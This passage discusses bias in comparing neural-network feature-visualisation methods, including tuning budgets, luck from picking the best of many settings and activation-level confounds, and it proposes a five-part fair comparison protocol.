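Researchers usually tune their own method and may run the older one with its published or default settings. The new method's settings may then suit the network better. Its score may also be higher partly by luck, because trying many settings and keeping the best score selects for favourable noise.

The second advantage is easy to calculate. Five settings with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Suppose that all are equally good and that their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. If Φ(z) is the probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the average, the probability that all 243 are is

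Φ(z)²⁴³

This equals one half at z ≈ 2.76, so the median best score is about 2.76 standard deviations above the average. The expected best score is slightly higher, at about 2.8 standard deviations.

For example, suppose a classifier has a 50% chance of recognising each image, whatever combination of settings produced it, and the researcher scores each combination on 100 images. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points.

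| Settings tuned | Combinations tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 54% |
| 2 | 9 | 1.49 | 57% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 4 | 81 | 2.43 | 62% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.81 | 64% |

The tuned method appears to beat the default baseline by 14 points, although the two are equally good. On new images, the tuned method's expected score falls to 50%.

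The gain is usually smaller in real tuning. If the researcher tests all combinations on the same units, some of the noise affects every score equally and can't influence the choice. If this shared noise makes up three quarters of the variance, the expected gain halves to 7 points. Similar combinations also tend to get similar scores, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score by luck.

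Some combinations of settings really are better than others. If real differences and noise contribute equally to the variance in scores, about half of the top-scoring combination's apparent advantage will remain on new units. Tuning is therefore worthwhile, but its benefit has to be measured on units that weren't used for tuning.

On FlexiViT, MACO's transfer score was 41 points above the 2017 method's 40%, a gap too large for luck to explain. With 500 images, the standard deviation at 40% is about 2.2 points, so picking the best of 243 equally good combinations of settings would add only about 6 points. Unsuitable settings for the baseline could still explain part of the gap.

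### Two networks under one network's settings

Giving every network the same settings seems fair, but it can favour the network for which somebody chose them. Imagine two networks that are equally easy to visualise but need different amounts of jitter:

| Jitter | Recognisable images, network A | Recognisable images, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 60% | 40% |
| 8 pixels | 80% | 60% |
| 16 pixels | 60% | 80% |
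| 32 pixels | 40% | 60% |

A researcher who tunes the jitter on network A will choose 8 pixels and find network B 20 points less interpretable than A. Tuning on B reverses the result, and tuning each network separately gives a tie. The step sizes that Baust and colleagues chose for three classifiers suggest that the best settings often differ between networks.

The same doubt applies to Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's comparison of GoogLeNet with newer networks, but only to its synthetic images, because dataset examples involve no search.

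In TEXTER, a ranking changed even though the networks stayed the same. Yamauchi and colleagues checked how often a classifier assigned the synthetic image and the original photograph to the same class.

| Network | Image made from the six top neurons | Image made from the six top autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |

The first column suggests that the transformer is almost impossible to visualise with MACO, and the second that it is easier to visualise than ResNet-50. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer mixing many features in each neuron, which the autoencoder separates. This is plausible, but they did not test whether different MACO settings would also have made the transformer's neurons easier to visualise.

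Gustav and colleagues faced a similar problem when they chose a layer. They inspected colorectal tissue atlases for all 24 layers and chose layer 14 because it separated the tissue types well without being too specialised. They then used the same layer for three sets of cancer types. Agreement between pathologists was 0.58 on the colorectal atlas but only 0.11 on the atlas with the most detailed cancer labels. The finer labels are harder in any case, as the scans show, but the layer had been chosen for the first task, and later layers gave more detailed reconstructions that might have suited the other tasks better.

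### Methods at different activation levels

A method can produce more natural pictures simply by exciting the unit less. Lucid's tutorial prints the activation of channel 476 at the end of each 512-step run:

| Transformations | Activation after 512 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 2,420 |
| Jitter of 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| Default set | 1,151 |
| A stronger set | 1,196 |

The default set of transformations roughly halves the activation. If its picture is clearer than the one made without transformations, comparing the two can't show whether the transformations removed noise unrelated to the unit or the search just stopped at a less extreme image.

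The network receives only the transformed copy of the image, so each of these values was recorded under different conditions, which also makes them hard to compare. The stronger set finished 4% higher than the default set, but each value comes from a single run, so we can't tell whether the difference is real.

A comparison can also favour the method that reaches the higher activation. For a linear unit, running plain gradient ascent from a grey image for twice as long doubles the activation and the contrast but leaves the pattern unchanged. People might well rate the higher-contrast image as clearer, although it contains no new information about the unit.

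To make a fair comparison, the researcher can save images at intervals during each search, which Lucent already supports, then measure the activation of the untransformed images and compare those with activations closest to a common target. The target could be the average activation of the unit's top dataset examples, which has the same meaning for every network. Stopping a search early strengthens its implicit prior, so the researcher should repeat the comparison at several targets. If a method often fails to reach a target, the researcher should report its failure rate.

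### A fair protocol

These problems suggest five requirements for a comparison between methods or networks:

1. Give every method the same tuning budget, and state whether the budget is a number of trials or an amount of computing time.
2. Tune on one set of units, fix the settings, and report results only for other units.
3. Repeat every search from several random starts, and report the spread as well as the average.
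4. Compare images that excite the unit equally, measured without transformations.
5. Report results over a range of settings, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on one value.

The number of runs needed depends on the difference the researcher wants to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two methods' five-run averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points at two standard deviations would take about 50 runs per method.

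Researchers have already met most of these requirements, at least partly, in separate studies:

| Requirement | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning | *Probing the Probes* used the same library defaults for every probe | The defaults may suit some directions better than others |
| Separate units | Yosinski and colleagues fixed one combination and published images of every channel in five layers | They had chosen the combination by eye |
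| Several starts | Park and colleagues used three random starts for each combination of settings | They gave no score for comparing the images |
| Equal activation | *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tuned three methods to similar average activations | Its description of one baseline is inconsistent |
| Range of settings | *Feature Accentuation* varied its penalty from one-millionth to one million | It did so for only two networks |

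None of these studies combines all five. Nobody could have adjusted untouched defaults to favour the result, an advantage that more careful tuning lacks. This makes them reasonable for comparing directions within a single layer, as *Probing the Probes* did, but they are a poor choice for comparing networks.

The full protocol would test 243 combinations on 20 units with three starts each, which requires 14,580 images. At 96 seconds per image, EnergyDPS would need about 16 days on one graphics processor. MACO would need about half that time, so giving both methods the same number of trials would not give them equal computing time. Testing 27 randomly chosen combinations would take EnergyDPS less than two days. It would also reduce the effect of luck on the best score, since the expected best of 27 equally good combinations is 2.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.8 for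 243.
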